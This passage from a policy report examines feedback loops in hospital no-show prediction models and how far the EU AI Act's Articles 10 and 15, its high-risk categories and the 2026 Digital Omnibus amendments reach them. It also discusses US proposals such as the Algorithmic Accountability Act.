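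Fear of lawsuits could also lead hospitals to choose a worse remedy. The race-aware schedule was the cheapest fix that Samorani and colleagues tested, but a hospital's lawyers might reject it because using race openly could bring a claim of intentional discrimination. Dropping individual predictions would be legally safer but more expensive, and a hospital might also stop using scores to target helpful phone calls.

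Hoffman and Podgurski instead favour a public body to oversee AI and a bill called the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make organisations track and report their tools' harmful effects. This seems better suited to feedback loops because it would not depend on a patient discovering the score. It would still need to specify a comparison group, or hospitals could report a high no-show rate among high-scoring patients as evidence that the model is accurate.

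### The European law that names feedback loops

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Article 15*, the European Commission's online guide to one part of the Act, includes a rule for those that keep learning after release. Developers must design them to prevent, as far as they can, "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the article calls feedback loops. The rule also requires suitable measures against any loops that occur.

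This rule states the problem well but covers only some of the systems that have it. In its introduction, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes systems that continue to learn as ones that automatically adapt how they work. A model that developers retrain by hand every year may therefore fall outside the rule. So may a fixed model that counts earlier no-shows, even though its outputs can influence its later inputs.

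Article 10 of the Act partly fills this gap. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. This requirement should also cover the data used to retrain a model by hand. But both articles refer to bias, and it is unclear whether a developer would look for it in a model whose predictions match the records perfectly. The radiotherapy model, for example, fitted its data exactly after retraining, while patients went without a treatment that would have helped them.

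Most attendance tools will escape both articles because they are not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for health care, but not appointment scheduling. This is how the categories would probably apply:

| Use of a model in the EU | High-risk? | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to remind or double-book | No | – |
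| Sorting patients by urgency in an emergency department | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding who loses a place in a public health service | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis warning that is a medical device and needs outside certification | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Private insurer's forecast of when to stop paying for care | Unclear | 2 December 2027, if it counts |

The dates are later than the original ones because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new date for the listed uses, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the new date for medical devices.

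The same no-show score could fall into different rows of the table, depending on its use. If a public hospital uses it to send text messages, the high-risk duties do not apply. If the hospital starts using it to decide whom to discharge for missed visits, those duties probably apply, and the hospital may also take on the developer's duties for changing the tool's purpose. The distinction is sensible because discharge can do more harm than a late appointment. But a patient given a six-week wait may also end up without care, and under the Act that wait counts as ordinary scheduling.

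The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, left the wording on feedback loops unchanged. It clarified that software used solely for purposes such as service efficiency is not a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health. This removes one way a scheduling tool inside a regulated product might have become high-risk.

Another amendment lets developers and users of ordinary AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to look for harmful bias. It mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs, so a hospital could rely on it to check whether double-booking mainly affects one ethnic group. However, the amendment "does not create any obligation" to run this check.

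The European Commission could still narrow the AI Act's duty on feedback loops for medical devices. By August 2027 it has to specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there, including those in Articles 10 and 15. Device law would then have to cover feedback loops.

### Where the duties stop

General laws on negligence and data protection apply to all these tools. The more specific duties cover the decision chain unevenly:

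| Step in the chain | Ordinary no-show model | High-risk system in the EU, once the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Data and score | In the US, developers of certified software must explain the model to users | Developers must check the training data and declare the model's accuracy |
| Staff action | General bans on discrimination | Automatic logs and human oversight |
| What the patient experiences | General bans on discrimination | Public services must assess likely harm before using most of the listed systems |
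| Recorded outcome | No specific duty | Developers must monitor performance and report serious incidents |
| Return to the data | No specific duty | Duties to look for bias and, if the system continues to learn, to address feedback loops |

Even the rules in the right-hand column contain no general requirement to compare patients routed by the score with similar patients routed without it. Human oversight can prevent obvious mistakes, but a scheduler who checks every booking cannot tell which patients missed appointments because they were given a late date. The Act also requires hospitals to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short to capture a loop that builds up over ten visits.

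Reports of serious incidents are unlikely to fill the gap. According to the AI Act Explorer, developers must report incidents in which a system's use leads to death, serious damage to health or certain other harms. A booking rule could cause hundreds of extra missed visits without any single one looking like an incident. A coma patient's death after a mistaken forecast would be serious enough to report, but the hospital would have to know the forecast was mistaken.

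The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems, including a template, by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to seek better evidence by asking developers to record what staff did with each score and, where ethical, to use a held-back comparison group. Developers would be free to ignore the template, and it would not apply to ordinary no-show models.
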